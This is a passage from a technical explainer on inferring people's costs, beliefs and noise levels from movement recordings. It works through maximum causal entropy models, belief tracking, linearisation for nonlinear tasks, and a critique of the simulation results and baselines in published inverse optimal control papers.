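The temperature also makes the scale of the costs matter. At a fixed temperature, doubling every cost halves the variance of an MCE agent's actions, but it doesn't change how an ordinary optimal agent behaves. The MCE agent's behaviour depends only on the ratio of cost to temperature, so an observer can fix the temperature and estimate the size of the costs, or fix the size of the costs and estimate the temperature. As the temperature falls to zero, the agent becomes an ordinary optimal one.

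### What the randomness means

An MCE agent behaves as though it valued randomness for its own sake. Rawat and Rust object that it isn't clear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy. In the economic models they review, the agent picks the best action according to tastes partly hidden from the observer. These models can give exactly the same probabilities without assuming that the agent values randomness. For a finite set of actions, this happens when the hidden part of each action's reward follows a bell-like curve called the extreme value distribution. The entropy term then equals the average contribution of the hidden rewards.

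Rawat and Rust also discuss a result by Matějka and McKay, in which the entropy represents the cost of learning about the options before choosing. This is closer to the tracker's situation, since a person who has looked only briefly may choose badly. However, that model covers a single choice, and Rawat and Rust note that a sequence of choices would require a model of the agent's changing beliefs, which the standard MCE policy doesn't have.

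An observer therefore can't conclude from a good MCE fit that a person was choosing at random. The fit shows how often the person departed from the best action and how much cost those departures added, but several processes could have caused them.

### Where perception goes missing

Neither the average nor the variance of the tracker's MCE policy depends on $\sigma$, the noise in the person's observations. If a person moves the cursor to the wrong place because they misjudged the dot's position, the MCE observer treats the error as a random choice by someone who saw the dot perfectly.

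This also distorts the inferred cost, because noisy perception makes people slow as well as erratic. Take a person with $\sigma^2 = 4$ who doesn't mind effort. Their filter gain is 0.39, so after the dot jumps, their belief closes on average 39% of the remaining distance per frame, and the cursor follows one frame behind. An observer who assumes perfect eyesight would attribute this rate of approach to a controller gain of 0.39, and so infer an effort weight of 4 instead of zero.

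A higher temperature can't reproduce the effect of misperception. It makes actions more variable around the same average, whereas misperception makes successive errors similar, because someone who thinks the dot is further left than it is will probably still think so in the next frame.

The principle itself doesn't require the agent to see everything. In another experiment, Ziebart and colleagues modelled a mechanic diagnosing a car that wouldn't start, conditioning the mechanic's actions on earlier test results and repairs instead of on the car's true condition. Even with a tenth of the training data, MCE predicted the next action better than a model based on the frequency of past actions. But an observer can do this only with a record of what the agent observed. The mechanic's test results can be logged, but nobody has a record of the tracker's momentary visual readings. Chen and Ziebart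 later developed a version of MCE for LQG problems.

The standard likelihood also requires the actions:

$$p(x_{1:T}, u_{1:T-1} \mid \theta) = p(x_1 \mid \theta) \prod_{t=1}^{T-1} p(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, u_t, \theta)\, \pi_t(u_t \mid x_t, \theta).$$

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) extends MCE to very large populations whose members respond to one another, but still requires the observer to have both states and actions.

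Motor noise can enter this likelihood through $p(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, u_t, \theta)$, which describes how actions change the state, but the likelihood has no corresponding term for sensory noise. To use MCE as a baseline when the actions are hidden, Straub and colleagues filled in the actions that would best explain each recorded movement if there were no motor noise.

For the tracker, the filled-in action is the cursor's whole displacement, including motor noise, so it matches every movement exactly. The likelihood therefore keeps rising as $\sigma_m$ shrinks towards zero, no matter how unsteady the hand is.

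### Combining random choice with noisy senses

Schultheis and colleagues had taken the opposite approach in 2021 by modelling the noise in the senses and muscles explicitly. The 2023 method of Straub and colleagues combines the two. Their agent has noisy senses and muscles and acts on its belief, but it also chooses its actions with MCE randomness. For the tracker, this gives

$$u_t = L(b_t - q_t) + \xi_t,$$

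where $b_t - q_t$ is the gap that the person perceives and $\xi_t$ is Gaussian with variance $\tau L^2/2$. In the general method, $\xi_t$ has covariance $-H_t^{-1}$, where $H_t$ is the curvature of the soft Q-function with respect to the action. Anyone working from the paper should know that it prints a factor of $H_t$ itself as the scale of this noise, which would make choices most erratic where mistakes cost most. The paper also prints a minus sign before the expected next value in the soft Q-function, where there should be a plus.

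Substituting this action into the original equation for the cursor's movement separates the sources of variability:

$$q_{t+1} - q_t = L(p_t - q_t) + L(b_t - p_t) + \xi_t + \sigma_m \varepsilon_t.$$

The term $L(p_t - q_t)$ is the action a person with perfect eyesight and a steady hand would take. The table shows the size of the remaining terms when $c = \sigma = \tau = 1$ and $\sigma_m = 0.5$.

| Source | Term | Variance | Correlation between successive frames |
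|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the belief | $L(b_t - p_t)$ | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Random choice | $\xi_t$ | 0.19 | 0 |
| Motor noise | $\sigma_m \varepsilon_t$ | 0.25 | 0 |

The total variance is 1.06. An observer who attributed all of it to random choice would need a temperature of about 5.5, even with the correct effort weight. The combined model can also explain the correlation in the first row, because the person carries their belief from one frame to the next.

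Random choice and motor noise are harder to separate. In this version of the tracker they have the same effect, because the person sees the cursor perfectly and can correct either one in the next frame. They differ if the cursor is blurred, because the person can predict the effect of a chosen action but can detect motor noise only by seeing its effect. Signal-dependent motor noise can also be distinguished from random choice because it grows with the size of the movement, while the randomness that MCE adds in a linear-quadratic problem does not.

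Straub and colleagues fix the temperature, which is the weight on entropy, at 1, so the cost function alone determines how random the choices are. In the tracker with $c = 1$, the standard deviation of the random choice is then 0.44 in whatever unit the observer uses for position, whether centimetres or metres. An observer who changes units must therefore rescale the cost or the temperature to keep describing the same person.

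## How can behaviour be scored when beliefs and actions are both hidden?

An observer has to compute the combined model's likelihood from the recorded states alone, because nobody recorded the agent's beliefs or actions.

### One forecast per time step

The probability of a whole trajectory is a product of forecasts:

$$p(x_{1:T} \mid \theta) = p(x_1 \mid \theta) \prod_{t=1}^{T-1} p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}, \theta).$$

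Each factor after the first is the probability density that the model assigns to the next state, given all the states so far. In practice, the observer adds the logarithms of the factors, so every time step contributes a score.

The recorded states aren't Markov, so each forecast must be based on the earlier states as well as the current one, since they are evidence about the agent's belief. Straub and Rothkopf start by writing the likelihood as an integral over every sequence of observations the agent might have had. For a trial of a thousand frames, this integral covers at least a thousand unknown numbers, which makes it infeasible to compute all at once.

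### State and belief as one system

If an observer knew the agent's present state $x_t$ and belief $b_t$, nothing earlier would help predict the next state and belief. The pair $(x_t, b_t)$ is therefore Markov, even though $x_t$ alone is not. The belief determines the action, apart from fresh randomness in the choice. The state and the action determine the next state, apart from fresh motor noise. The state also determines the agent's next sensory reading, apart from fresh sensory noise, and the old belief, the action and the reading together determine the new belief.

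For an LQG agent, the observer gets the equations for this pair by putting the policy $u_t = -L_t b_t$ and the reading $y_t = H x_t + W w_t$ into the equations for the state and the filter:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t - B L_t b_t + V v_t,$$

$$b_{t+1} = K_t H x_t + (A - B L_t - K_t H)\, b_t + K_t W w_t.$$

The action no longer appears in either line. Since it depends on the belief, an observer who knows how probable each belief is also knows how probable each action is. The MCE baseline instead fills in a value for the action.

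The idea of tracking the state and the belief together came from robotics. *LQG-MP*, by Berg, Abbeel and Goldberg, used it to plan paths for robots with imprecise motors and sensors. Before a robot moves, the method calculates where the robot is likely to be at each point along a path, which gives, for example, its chance of avoiding a collision. An observer of behaviour runs the same calculation afterwards and corrects it at every step with the recorded state.

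Straub and Rothkopf extended the system to people who have a mistaken idea of how the dot moves. The state then follows the dynamics the experimenter programmed, while the belief follows the dynamics the person assumes.

### Belief tracking

The observer doesn't know $b_t$ but can maintain a probability distribution over it, $p(b_t \mid x_{1:t})$. This distribution summarises everything in the earlier states that is relevant to the next forecast. *Belief tracking* updates it in three steps:

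1. Propagate the distribution through the joint dynamics, to get a forecast of the next state and the next belief together:
$$p(x_{t+1}, b_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}) = \int p(x_{t+1}, b_{t+1} \mid x_t, b_t)\, p(b_t \mid x_{1:t})\, db_t.$$
2. Marginalise, which means adding up over all possible values of the next belief. This leaves a forecast of the state alone, and its density at the recorded state is the factor that the likelihood needs:
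$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}) = \int p(x_{t+1}, b_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t})\, db_{t+1}.$$
3. Condition on the recorded state, to find out what it reveals about the next belief:
$$p(b_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t+1}) = \frac{p(x_{t+1}, b_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t})}{p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t})}.$$

The result of the third step is the starting point for the next time step. This replaces an intractable integral over a thousand readings with a thousand small integrals. For an LQG agent, every distribution is Gaussian and each step has an exact formula, but nonlinear dynamics require local linearisation.

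The agent is uncertain about the state, with error covariance $P_t$, while the observer is uncertain about the agent's belief, with covariance $\Sigma_t$. A person tracking a faint dot may have very little idea where it is, even when the observer knows fairly well what the person's best guess is. $P_t$ affects the observer's calculation only through the filter gain.

### A single step in numbers

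Take an agent that is trying to bring a single number $x$ to zero. Writing $x'$ and $b'$ for the next state and belief, its equations are

$$x' = x - Lb + \text{motor noise}, \qquad b' = b - Lb + K(y - b).$$

The recorded state is $x = 2$. The observer has inferred from earlier states that the agent's belief has mean 1.5 and variance 0.25, so the agent probably thinks it is closer to zero than it is. Both gains are 0.4, the motor noise has variance 0.09, and the sensory noise has variance 1.

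The reading $y$ is 2 plus sensory noise, so the second equation becomes $b' = 0.2b + 0.8 + 0.4 \times \text{sensory noise}$. Propagating the observer's distribution gives:

| | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Next state $x'$ | $2 - 0.4 \times 1.5 = 1.4$ | $0.4^2 \times 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.13$ |
| Next belief $b'$ | $0.2 \times 1.5 + 0.8 = 1.1$ | $0.2^2 \times 0.25 + 0.4^2 \times 1 = 0.17$ |

The covariance between them is $-0.4 \times 0.2 \times 0.25 = -0.02$. To marginalise, the observer just ignores the second row. If the next recorded state is 1.0, its log density is

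$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi \times 0.13) - \frac{(1.0 - 1.4)^2}{2 \times 0.13} = -0.51.$$

Conditioning then moves the mean of the next belief to

$$1.1 + \frac{-0.02}{0.13}\,(1.0 - 1.4) = 1.16.$$

The estimated belief went up even though the state came out lower than forecast, because the agent moved by 1.0 when the observer expected 0.6. Either motor noise added to the movement, or the agent thought it had further to go and so acted more strongly. Motor noise accounts for 0.09 of the forecast variance of 0.13, and uncertainty about the belief for the other 0.04, so the observer attributes about 69% of the extra movement to noise and 31% to the belief. The agent's belief before it moved was therefore probably about 1.81 instead of 1.5. Only a fifth of that 0.31 difference carries over into the next belief, because of the factor 0.2, so the estimate rises by 0.06.

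The direction of this correction depends on the source of the randomness. Suppose the agent also adds a random choice with variance 0.05 to its action, as in the combined model. The agent knows what it chose, so the choice shifts its state and its belief by the same amount, and the covariance changes from $-0.02$ to $+0.03$. The same recorded state now lowers the estimated belief to 1.03, because the agent may have deliberately moved further, and its belief would account for that.

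The example also shows why the states alone aren't Markov. From $x = 1.0$, the observer forecasts that the agent will move to $1.0 - 0.4 \times 1.16 = 0.54$. In a second recording, the agent starts at 0 with its belief also around 0, again with variance 0.25, and then moves to 1.0. Motor noise probably caused the move, and the agent has had no chance to notice it. The estimated belief is $-0.15$, so the forecast for the next state is 1.06. The present state is the same in both recordings, but the observer expects the first agent to move about halfway to zero and the second to stay roughly where it is.

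The sensory variance of 1 contributes nothing to the forecast variance of 0.13, because a reading changes the belief first and affects movement only one step later. Once the observer has a distribution for the current belief, they can therefore learn about the hand and the controller from a single movement, but not about the quality of the latest reading. The observer has to infer how good the agent's eyesight is from how movements relate to each other over several frames.

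For the same reason, the observer can never know the agent's belief exactly. Conditioning reduces the variance of the next belief only from 0.17 to 0.167, and if the gains stay the same, the variance settles at about 0.165 however long the recording lasts. Nearly all of that, 0.16, comes from the agent's latest reading, which hasn't yet influenced anything the observer can record.

### From scores to parameters

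Suppose the agent minimises $x^2 + cu^2$ in each time step over a long trial. By the earlier formula for the controller gain, $L = 0.4$ corresponds to an effort weight $c$ of 3.75. An agent with $c = 1.11$ would have $L = 0.6$ but the same filter gain, because an LQG agent's filter doesn't depend on its costs. With $L = 0.6$, the forecast for the next state has mean 1.1 and variance 0.18, and the log density at 1.0 is $-0.09$, compared with $-0.51$ for $L = 0.4$. The recorded movement is therefore about 1.5 times as probable with an effort weight of 1.11 as with 3.75.

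Each frame provides very weak evidence, but the evidence accumulates. If one set of parameters gives a natural log-likelihood that is higher than another's by an average of 0.01 per frame, then after a thousand frames the recording is about 22,000 times as probable under the better set.

*Maximum likelihood* estimation looks for the parameters with the highest total score. For each candidate, the observer solves the agent's control problem to get the gains, runs belief tracking through every trial, and adds up the log-likelihoods. Schultheis and colleagues search with an optimiser called BOBYQA, which fits a quadratic surface to the scores so far and needs no derivatives. They start it from ten random points in case it gets stuck on a minor peak. The slowest step is solving the control problem again for every candidate, which takes about a second on an ordinary computer for a simple reaching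 task. That is tolerable for three parameters but becomes a serious obstacle with many more.

*Bayesian* estimation multiplies the likelihood by a prior distribution, which describes what the observer thought plausible beforehand:

$$p(\theta \mid x_{1:T}) \propto p(x_{1:T} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta).$$

For the effort weight, Straub and Rothkopf use a half-Cauchy prior with a scale of 1. This prior allows only positive values, puts half of its probability below 1, and has a long tail, so it doesn't rule out large values. Its density at $c = 1.11$ is 6.7 times its density at 3.75. Combined with the likelihood ratio of 1.5 from the single step above, this favours the smaller value by about ten to one. After one frame, most of that preference comes from the prior, but a few hundred frames of consistent evidence would outweigh it.

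The posterior rarely has a convenient formula, so Straub and Rothkopf draw samples from it with NUTS, an algorithm that uses the gradient of the log likelihood to guide the sampling. They can compute this gradient automatically because their tracker is an ordinary LQG agent with constant gains.

In simulations with 200 sets of parameters, Straub and Rothkopf found that two minutes of tracking gave a 95% credible interval for perceptual uncertainty of, on average, 0.8 to 1.3 times the true value. They compare this with another group's simulations of the traditional yes-or-no method, in which 800 trials (roughly 20 minutes) gave an interval of 0.6 to 1.6 times the true value. Tracking seems to provide at least ten times as much information per minute, if the person behaves as the model assumes.

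A posterior also shows which combinations of parameters fit about equally well. A maximum likelihood search returns a single best point, which doesn't show whether the likelihood has a long, nearly flat ridge. Schultheis and colleagues expect unique estimates to be harder to find as the number of parameters grows, and suggest adding informative priors and using their likelihood to sample from the posterior.

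### Noise that depends on a hidden action

The exact formulas assume noise of constant size, but signal-dependent motor noise varies with the action. When the action is hidden, the observer doesn't know how large the noise was.

Suppose the motor noise in the worked step had a standard deviation half the size of the action, instead of a constant one. The expected action has size 0.6, which gives a standard deviation of 0.3 and the same variance as before, 0.09. But the action is $-0.4b$ and $b$ is uncertain, so the amount of noise is uncertain too. The agent acted more strongly, and so with more noise, if its belief was 2.5 than if it was 0.5. The forecast is therefore a blend of narrow and wide bell curves, with a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian.

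Schultheis and colleagues handle this by *moment matching*. They calculate the exact mean and covariance of the blend and carry on with a Gaussian that has the same ones. In the example, the average variance of the motor noise is

$$0.5^2 \times 0.4^2 \times \mathbb{E}[b^2] = 0.04 \times (1.5^2 + 0.25) = 0.10,$$

so the forecast variance rises from 0.13 to 0.14. The extra 0.01 is there because the observer is unsure how strongly the agent acted.

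In the general case, let $m_t$ be the mean of the observer's distribution over the agent's belief. Signal-dependent motor noise adds

$$\sum_i C_i L_t \left(\Sigma_t + m_t m_t^\top\right) L_t^\top C_i^\top$$

to the covariance of the next state, and signal-dependent sensory noise adds

$$\sum_i K_t D_i x_t x_t^\top D_i^\top K_t^\top$$

to the covariance of the next belief. The sensory term doesn't distort the Gaussian shape, because its size depends on the state, which the observer has recorded. Both terms do mean more work, however. With constant noise, the observer can calculate $\Sigma_t$ once and use it for every trial, whereas now it depends on the path that the agent took.

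Moment matching loses some information at the conditioning step. An unusually large jump in either direction suggests that the agent acted strongly, since strong actions are noisier. A Gaussian update can't capture this, because it moves the estimate in opposite directions for positive and negative surprises.

To check the approximation, Schultheis and colleagues simulated 10,000 reaches and compared their distribution with the one moment matching predicts. They measured the difference with a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence was 0.0016 for moment matching and 6.05 for a model with constant noise of the same average size. This is weaker support than it seems, because the measure uses only the mean and variance at each time step, which moment matching is designed to get right. It couldn't have detected a problem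 with the tails.

### How well the 2021 method recovers costs

A better test is whether the method finds the right parameters. Schultheis and colleagues simulated a single-joint arm reaching for a target. They penalized the agent for missing the target, for effort throughout the movement, and for any velocity or acceleration remaining at the end. The observer knew the dynamics and all the noise levels, and had to infer the weights on the effort, velocity and acceleration penalties from 100 reaches.

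Across many combinations of true weights, the root mean squared error in the logarithms of the weights was 0.027. If these are natural logarithms, a typical estimate was off by about 3%. When the inference used ordinary LQG and left out the signal-dependent noise, the error was 1.766, or a factor of almost six.

Schultheis and colleagues also gave ordinary LQG an advantage by setting its constant noise to the average size of the noise in the simulated reaches, which an observer of real behaviour wouldn't know without already knowing the parameters. The error was still 0.702, or a factor of two. Constant noise can have the right average and still be wrong at nearly every moment, and in this task it made the early part of the reach too variable. Inference with LQG also wrongly attributes the agent's caution about noisy movements to a dislike of effort, as would happen with the mouse tracker.

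The error fell roughly as the number of reaches to the power of $-0.78$, so doubling the data cut it by about 42%. If moment matching introduces a bias of its own, the error would eventually stop falling as more data is added. Schultheis and colleagues saw no sign of such a bias down to errors of about 0.03, but they didn't rule out a smaller one.

In 2,000 randomly generated control problems, each with two effort weights to infer, the method's estimates were generally very close to the truth. They were also close for a model of rapid eye movements with one cost parameter, apart from a few outliers. In all of these tests, though, the simulated agent matched the observer's assumptions exactly, and only its costs were unknown. The tests therefore show that the likelihood works when its assumptions hold, which is necessary but much easier than explaining a real person's behaviour.

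### When the observer records only positions

When the equipment records only positions, as with the monkey data, the observer has the recording $o_t$ instead of the full state and must track $x_t$ and $b_t$ together. The three steps stay the same, except that the observer forecasts the next recording and conditions on it. Moment matching must now also approximate the sensory noise, because the size of that noise depends on the state, which the observer no longer knows.

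Schultheis and colleagues repeated the reaching simulation with only positions recorded, and got these errors, again on the logarithms of the weights:

| Cost | Full state recorded | Only position recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.024 | 0.040 |
| Final velocity | 0.021 | 0.11 |
| Final acceleration | 0.031 | 0.26 |

The estimate of effort is almost as accurate, but the error for final acceleration grows about eightfold, to roughly 30% if the logarithms are natural. When Schultheis and colleagues simulated reaches with the wrongly estimated weights, the positions looked much the same as before. They suspect that several combinations of weights produce almost the same hand path. If so, measuring velocity or acceleration might help, but a better optimiser wouldn't.

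The agent's beliefs were easier to recover. Schultheis and colleagues simulated 20 reaches of 30 time steps each and used noisy recordings of position to estimate what the agent believed about its position, velocity and acceleration at each step. The estimates were quite accurate when compared with the simulated agent's actual beliefs. This comparison isn't possible with a living subject, so in that case the estimates are only as trustworthy as the model that produced them.

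## How is the likelihood computed for nonlinear systems, and how accurate is it?

Belief tracking has exact formulas for linear dynamics because a linear function of Gaussian variables is Gaussian. Nonlinear dynamics, such as those of an arm with an elbow, make the distribution non-Gaussian, so the exact formulas no longer apply. Straub and colleagues replace the dynamics at each time step with a first-order linear approximation. Under this approximation the distribution stays Gaussian, and the observer can propagate, marginalise and condition as before.

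### The four Jacobians

The state and the belief still form one system, in which the present pair determines the next pair apart from fresh noise:

$$\begin{bmatrix} x_{t+1} \\ b_{t+1} \end{bmatrix} = g(x_t, b_t, v_t, w_t, \xi_t).$$

Here $v_t$ is the motor noise, $w_t$ is the sensory noise, and $\xi_t$ is the randomness in the agent's choice, all as standard Gaussian draws. The function $g$ contains the agent's extended Kalman filter and its policy from iterative LQG,

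$$u_t = \bar u_t + l_t + L_t (b_t - \bar x_t) + G_t \xi_t,$$

where $\bar x_t$ and $\bar u_t$ make up the nominal trajectory. The matrix $G_t$ gives the random choice the covariance that maximum causal entropy requires.

The observer has recorded $x_t$, but has only a Gaussian distribution for $b_t$, with mean $m_t$ and covariance $\Sigma_t$. They expand $g$ around the mean belief, with every noise set to zero:

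$$g(x_t, b_t, v_t, w_t, \xi_t) \approx g(x_t, m_t, 0, 0, 0) + J_b (b_t - m_t) + J_v v_t + J_w w_t + J_\xi \xi_t.$$

Each $J$ is a *Jacobian*, a matrix containing the slope of every output with respect to every input. The state doesn't need a Jacobian, because the observer knows its value.

In the table below, subscripts on $f$ and $h$ mark slopes, so $f_u$ is the slope of the dynamics with respect to the action. The last column gives the values for the one-number agent from the belief-tracking example, including its random choice with variance 0.05.

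| Jacobian | Effect on next state | Effect on next belief | One-number agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief, $J_b$ | $f_u L_t$ | $f_x + f_u L_t - K_t h_x$ | −0.4 and 0.2 |
| Motor noise, $J_v$ | $f_v$ | 0 | 0.3 and 0 |
| Sensory noise, $J_w$ | 0 | $K_t h_w$ | 0 and 0.4 |
| Policy noise, $J_\xi$ | $f_u G_t$ | $f_u G_t$ | 0.22 and 0.22 |

The joint forecast for the next state and belief is then Gaussian, with mean $g(x_t, m_t, 0, 0, 0)$ and covariance

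$$J_b \Sigma_t J_b^\top + J_v J_v^\top + J_w J_w^\top + J_\xi J_\xi^\top.$$

For the one-number agent, whose belief had a variance of 0.25, this gives a variance of 0.18 for the next state, 0.22 for the next belief, and a covariance of 0.03. The exact calculation gives the same numbers, because the tangent to a linear function is the function itself.

The motor noise entry in the belief column is zero because the agent predicts its next state from the action it sent, and can't know about the motor noise until it sees the result. The paper's appendix prints a nonzero entry there, as though the agent knew its motor noise immediately. In the original example without random choice, that entry would change the covariance from −0.02 to +0.07. An unexpectedly large movement would then lower the estimated belief to 0.88 instead of raising it to 1.16.

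The appendix has two other slips. It prints the controller gain $L_t$ where $G_t$ belongs, and it evaluates the sensory noise at the agent's belief instead of the true state, which matters for an agent that sees better in some places than others, such as near a light. These slips needn't have affected the results, because Straub and colleagues computed their Jacobians by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule directly to the code for $g$.

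If the agent sees the state perfectly, the belief and sensory-noise terms disappear. The next state then depends only on the current one, so the observer doesn't need to track the agent's belief.

### What the tangent leaves out

The tangent approximation works well when the observer is fairly sure what the agent believes. Suppose a walker covers one metre per time step, and the observer's best guess is that the walker believes they are heading due east. The eastward progress the walker believes they make, in metres per step, is the cosine of their believed heading, measured from due east. If the observer's standard deviation for that heading is 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), the tangent gives an average progress of 1 metre, and the exact average is 0.995 metres. If the standard deviation is 1 radian (57 degrees), the tangent still gives 1 metre, but the exact average is 0.61 metres.

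The tangent also simplifies signal-dependent motor noise, because a first-order expansion uses only the expected action. In the earlier example, it gives a variance of 0.09, while moment matching gave 0.10, including 0.01 for the observer's uncertainty about the action. In this respect, the 2023 method is slightly cruder than the 2021 method of Schultheis and colleagues. The difference matters most when the expected action is close to zero but the observer is unsure of the agent's belief, because the agent may then be acting, and producing noise, in a direction the observer can't predict.

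### Linearising around the recording

The agent's controller and filter also depend on linear approximations taken along a nominal trajectory. An observer who used iterative LQG to find this trajectory would have to repeat the whole planning loop for every candidate set of parameters.

Straub and colleagues avoid this by using the recorded trajectory as the nominal one. If the agent was acting well, its actual path should be close to its plan. One backward pass along the recording gives an approximately optimal controller for the candidate parameters, and one forward pass gives the filter. Their research group's published code, RothkopfLab's *Non-linear inverse optimal control (nioc)*, has separate routines for this single iteration.

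Linearising the dynamics also requires actions. The observer fills them in as for the MCE baseline, by finding the action that best explains each recorded movement without motor noise:

$$\hat u_t = \arg\min_u \, \lVert x_{t+1} - f(x_t, u, 0) \rVert^2.$$

The paper prints "arg max" here, which would select the worst-fitting action. The observer solves this least-squares problem with the Gauss–Newton method, which replaces $f$ with its tangent, solves the resulting linear problem, and repeats.

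The MCE baseline treats these stand-in actions as data. The new method uses them only to choose the points at which it makes its local approximations, and its belief tracking still treats the real actions as unknown. Errors in the stand-in actions therefore affect the result much less. With linear dynamics and quadratic costs, they have no effect, because the approximations are the same at every point.

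Using the recording also helps when a task has several locally optimal solutions. Suppose a person can walk around an obstacle on either side. A planner starting from scratch might find the route on the left, and a recorded walk around the right would then have a likelihood close to zero. Linearising around the recording gives the controller for the route the person took. But the observer then learns little from the choice of route, although taking the longer way round may reveal something about the person's costs.

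The recording also contains noise that the agent couldn't have planned for. And an agent with parameters far from the true ones would not have taken the recorded path, so the approximate likelihood is probably most accurate when the observer tries parameters near the true ones.

### Gradients when part of the state is missing

With the linearisation fixed, the observer can compute the gradient of the likelihood by automatic differentiation and use it to search for better parameters. Straub and colleagues run this search with L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the likelihood from successive gradients.

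If the recording lacks part of the state, such as velocity, the observer has no complete trajectory to linearise around, so they must run iterative LQG for each candidate set of parameters and work out how the resulting plan depends on them. Differentiating through every iteration of the planning loop proved numerically unstable and gave wrong gradients.

Straub and colleagues propose two alternatives. In the simpler one, the observer runs the planner until it converges, holds the linearisation fixed, and differentiates one additional backward pass. This method ignores how the parameters affect the nominal trajectory.

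*Implicit differentiation* includes that effect without going back through the loop. Let $X$ be the settled plan, including its states, its actions and the quantities that determine the controller. Another iteration, $\eta$, would leave the plan unchanged, so $X = \eta(X, \theta)$. Differentiating both sides gives

$$\left( I - \frac{\partial \eta}{\partial X} \right) \frac{dX}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial \eta}{\partial \theta},$$

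which is a linear system that the observer can solve for $dX/d\theta$.

The mouse tracker provides a small example. The price $S$ of a future squared gap satisfies $S = 1 + Sc/(S+c)$, so it is 1.618 when the effort weight $c$ is 1. The right-hand side has a slope of 0.146 with respect to $S$ and 0.382 with respect to $c$. Implicit differentiation gives

$$\frac{dS}{dc} = \frac{0.382}{1 - 0.146} = 0.447.$$

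If the observer treated the $S$ on the right as a constant, they would get 0.382, about 15% too low. The simpler alternative makes the same kind of error by holding the nominal trajectory constant instead. A gradient with a modest error can still lead the search in roughly the right direction.

On simulated reaching, implicit differentiation took 243 seconds on average, differentiating only the last iteration took 103 seconds, and linearising around the recording took 129 seconds. All three gave similar estimates. Differentiating through the whole loop took 141 seconds and gave estimates far from the true values.

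Linearising around the recorded trajectory was therefore slower than one of the methods that plan repeatedly. This may be because a planner can reuse one plan for many similar reaches, while each recorded trajectory needs its own linearisation. This linearisation requires the full state, so the observer must have had it in this test. The comparison doesn't show how well the two alternatives work when part of the state is missing, which is the case they are meant for.

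### Four simulated tasks

Straub and colleagues tested the method on four tasks:

- **Reaching:** an arm with two joints moves its hand to a target.
- **Navigation:** a walker steers towards a target while judging its distance and direction imperfectly.
- **Pendulum:** the agent swings a hanging pendulum upright.
- **Cart pole:** the agent moves a cart sideways while balancing a pole on it.

All the data were simulated, as Schultheis and colleagues state explicitly in a project report for the computing centre they used. This includes the data for reaching and navigation, which they call human behavioural tasks. The pendulum and cart pole are standard tests in control research, to which they added motor and sensory noise.

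In each task, the observer had to infer four parameters: the weights on effort and on velocity at the end of the movement, and the sizes of the motor noise and the sensory noise. The cost for reaching, for example, was

$$J = \lVert e_T - e^* \rVert^2 + c_v \lVert \dot e_T \rVert^2 + c_a \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \lVert u_t \rVert^2,$$

where $e_T$ is the hand's final position and $e^*$ is the target. The hand's position is a curved function of the joint angles, so this cost isn't quadratic in the state, as ordinary LQG would require. The motor noise grew with the action.

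For each task, Straub and colleagues drew 100 sets of parameters, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and simulated 50 trajectories of 50 time steps (200 for the cart pole) with each set. They measured the error of each estimate $\hat\theta$ as $|\theta - \hat\theta|/\theta$, so an estimate 11% too high or too low has an error of 0.11. The run times are for one maximum likelihood estimate with the new method on a single processor core.

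| Task | Median error, new method | Median error, MCE baseline | Mean run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0.11 | 0.93 | 140 s |
| Navigation | 0.31 | 1.99 | 64 s |
| Pendulum | 0.12 | 2.21 | 31 s |
| Cart pole | 0.41 | 3.82 | 115 s |

Errors of 11% or 12% are small enough for many purposes, but for the cart pole, half the estimates were off by at least 41%. An observer could use the cart-pole estimates to find the rough size of a parameter, but not to conclude that one person dislikes effort 20% more than another.

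Methods for linear systems have achieved smaller errors on simpler problems. Schultheis and colleagues' 2021 estimates were typically off by about 3%, but only the costs were unknown and each estimate used 100 reaches. The conference abstract *Inferring Beliefs and Control Parameters from Continuous Behavior* (2026) gives errors below 5% for a linear method that estimates the agent's control parameters directly, without assuming a cost function or optimal behaviour.

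It's hard to tell how much of the error comes from linearisation, because even an exact likelihood would give imperfect estimates from 50 trajectories. Repeating the tests with more data would have reduced the error due to chance but not the error due to linearisation.

The simulated agents planned with iterative LQG and updated their beliefs with an extended Kalman filter. The observer used the same approximations, so its model of the agents was essentially correct. A person may solve a nonlinear problem better than iterative LQG does, or just differently, and these tests don't show what the method would infer from that person's behaviour.

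The tests also involved very little random choice. The paper's equations use a temperature of 1, but Straub and colleagues set it to $10^{-6}$ for reaching and navigation and $10^{-3}$ for the pendulum and cart pole. At $10^{-6}$, the mouse tracker with $c = 1$ would choose movements with a standard deviation of 0.0004, compared with 0.44 at a temperature of 1. Almost all the variability therefore came from the senses and the muscles, and the tests don't show whether the method can separate these sources from random choice.

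Straub and colleagues also simulated reaches with the estimated parameters and found them visually indistinguishable from the originals. This is weak evidence that the estimates are right, because in the 2021 tests that recorded only positions, badly estimated weights also produced hand paths that looked correct.

### How fair is the baseline?

The baseline's errors are large enough to raise questions about the comparison. An estimate of zero has an error of exactly 1, so any larger error must come from an overestimate. If each median covers all four parameters together, as it seems to, about half the baseline's estimates for the cart pole were nearly five times the true value or more. Guessing a number close to zero for every parameter would have been more accurate than the baseline on three of the four tasks.

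The baseline had little chance of estimating some of these parameters. Its likelihood, as the paper writes it, has no term for sensory noise, so its estimate of that noise may depend mostly on where the search started. Straub and colleagues acknowledge that earlier MCE methods estimate only costs, and they let the baseline estimate noise too to allow a comparison.

The low temperature probably put the baseline at a further disadvantage. An MCE model can usually fit more variable behaviour by shrinking all the costs relative to the temperature. In these tasks, the weight on missing the target was fixed at 1 and the baseline apparently used the same tiny temperature as the new method, so it had no good way to fit actions that varied because the agent had misjudged its position.

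To show that the baseline was suitable, Straub and colleagues also tested it on agents that could see the state perfectly, and gave it their true actions. Its noise estimates were still poor. They attribute its trouble with noise in the main reaching test to its lack of a model of imperfect perception, but that would not explain the poor estimates for these agents.

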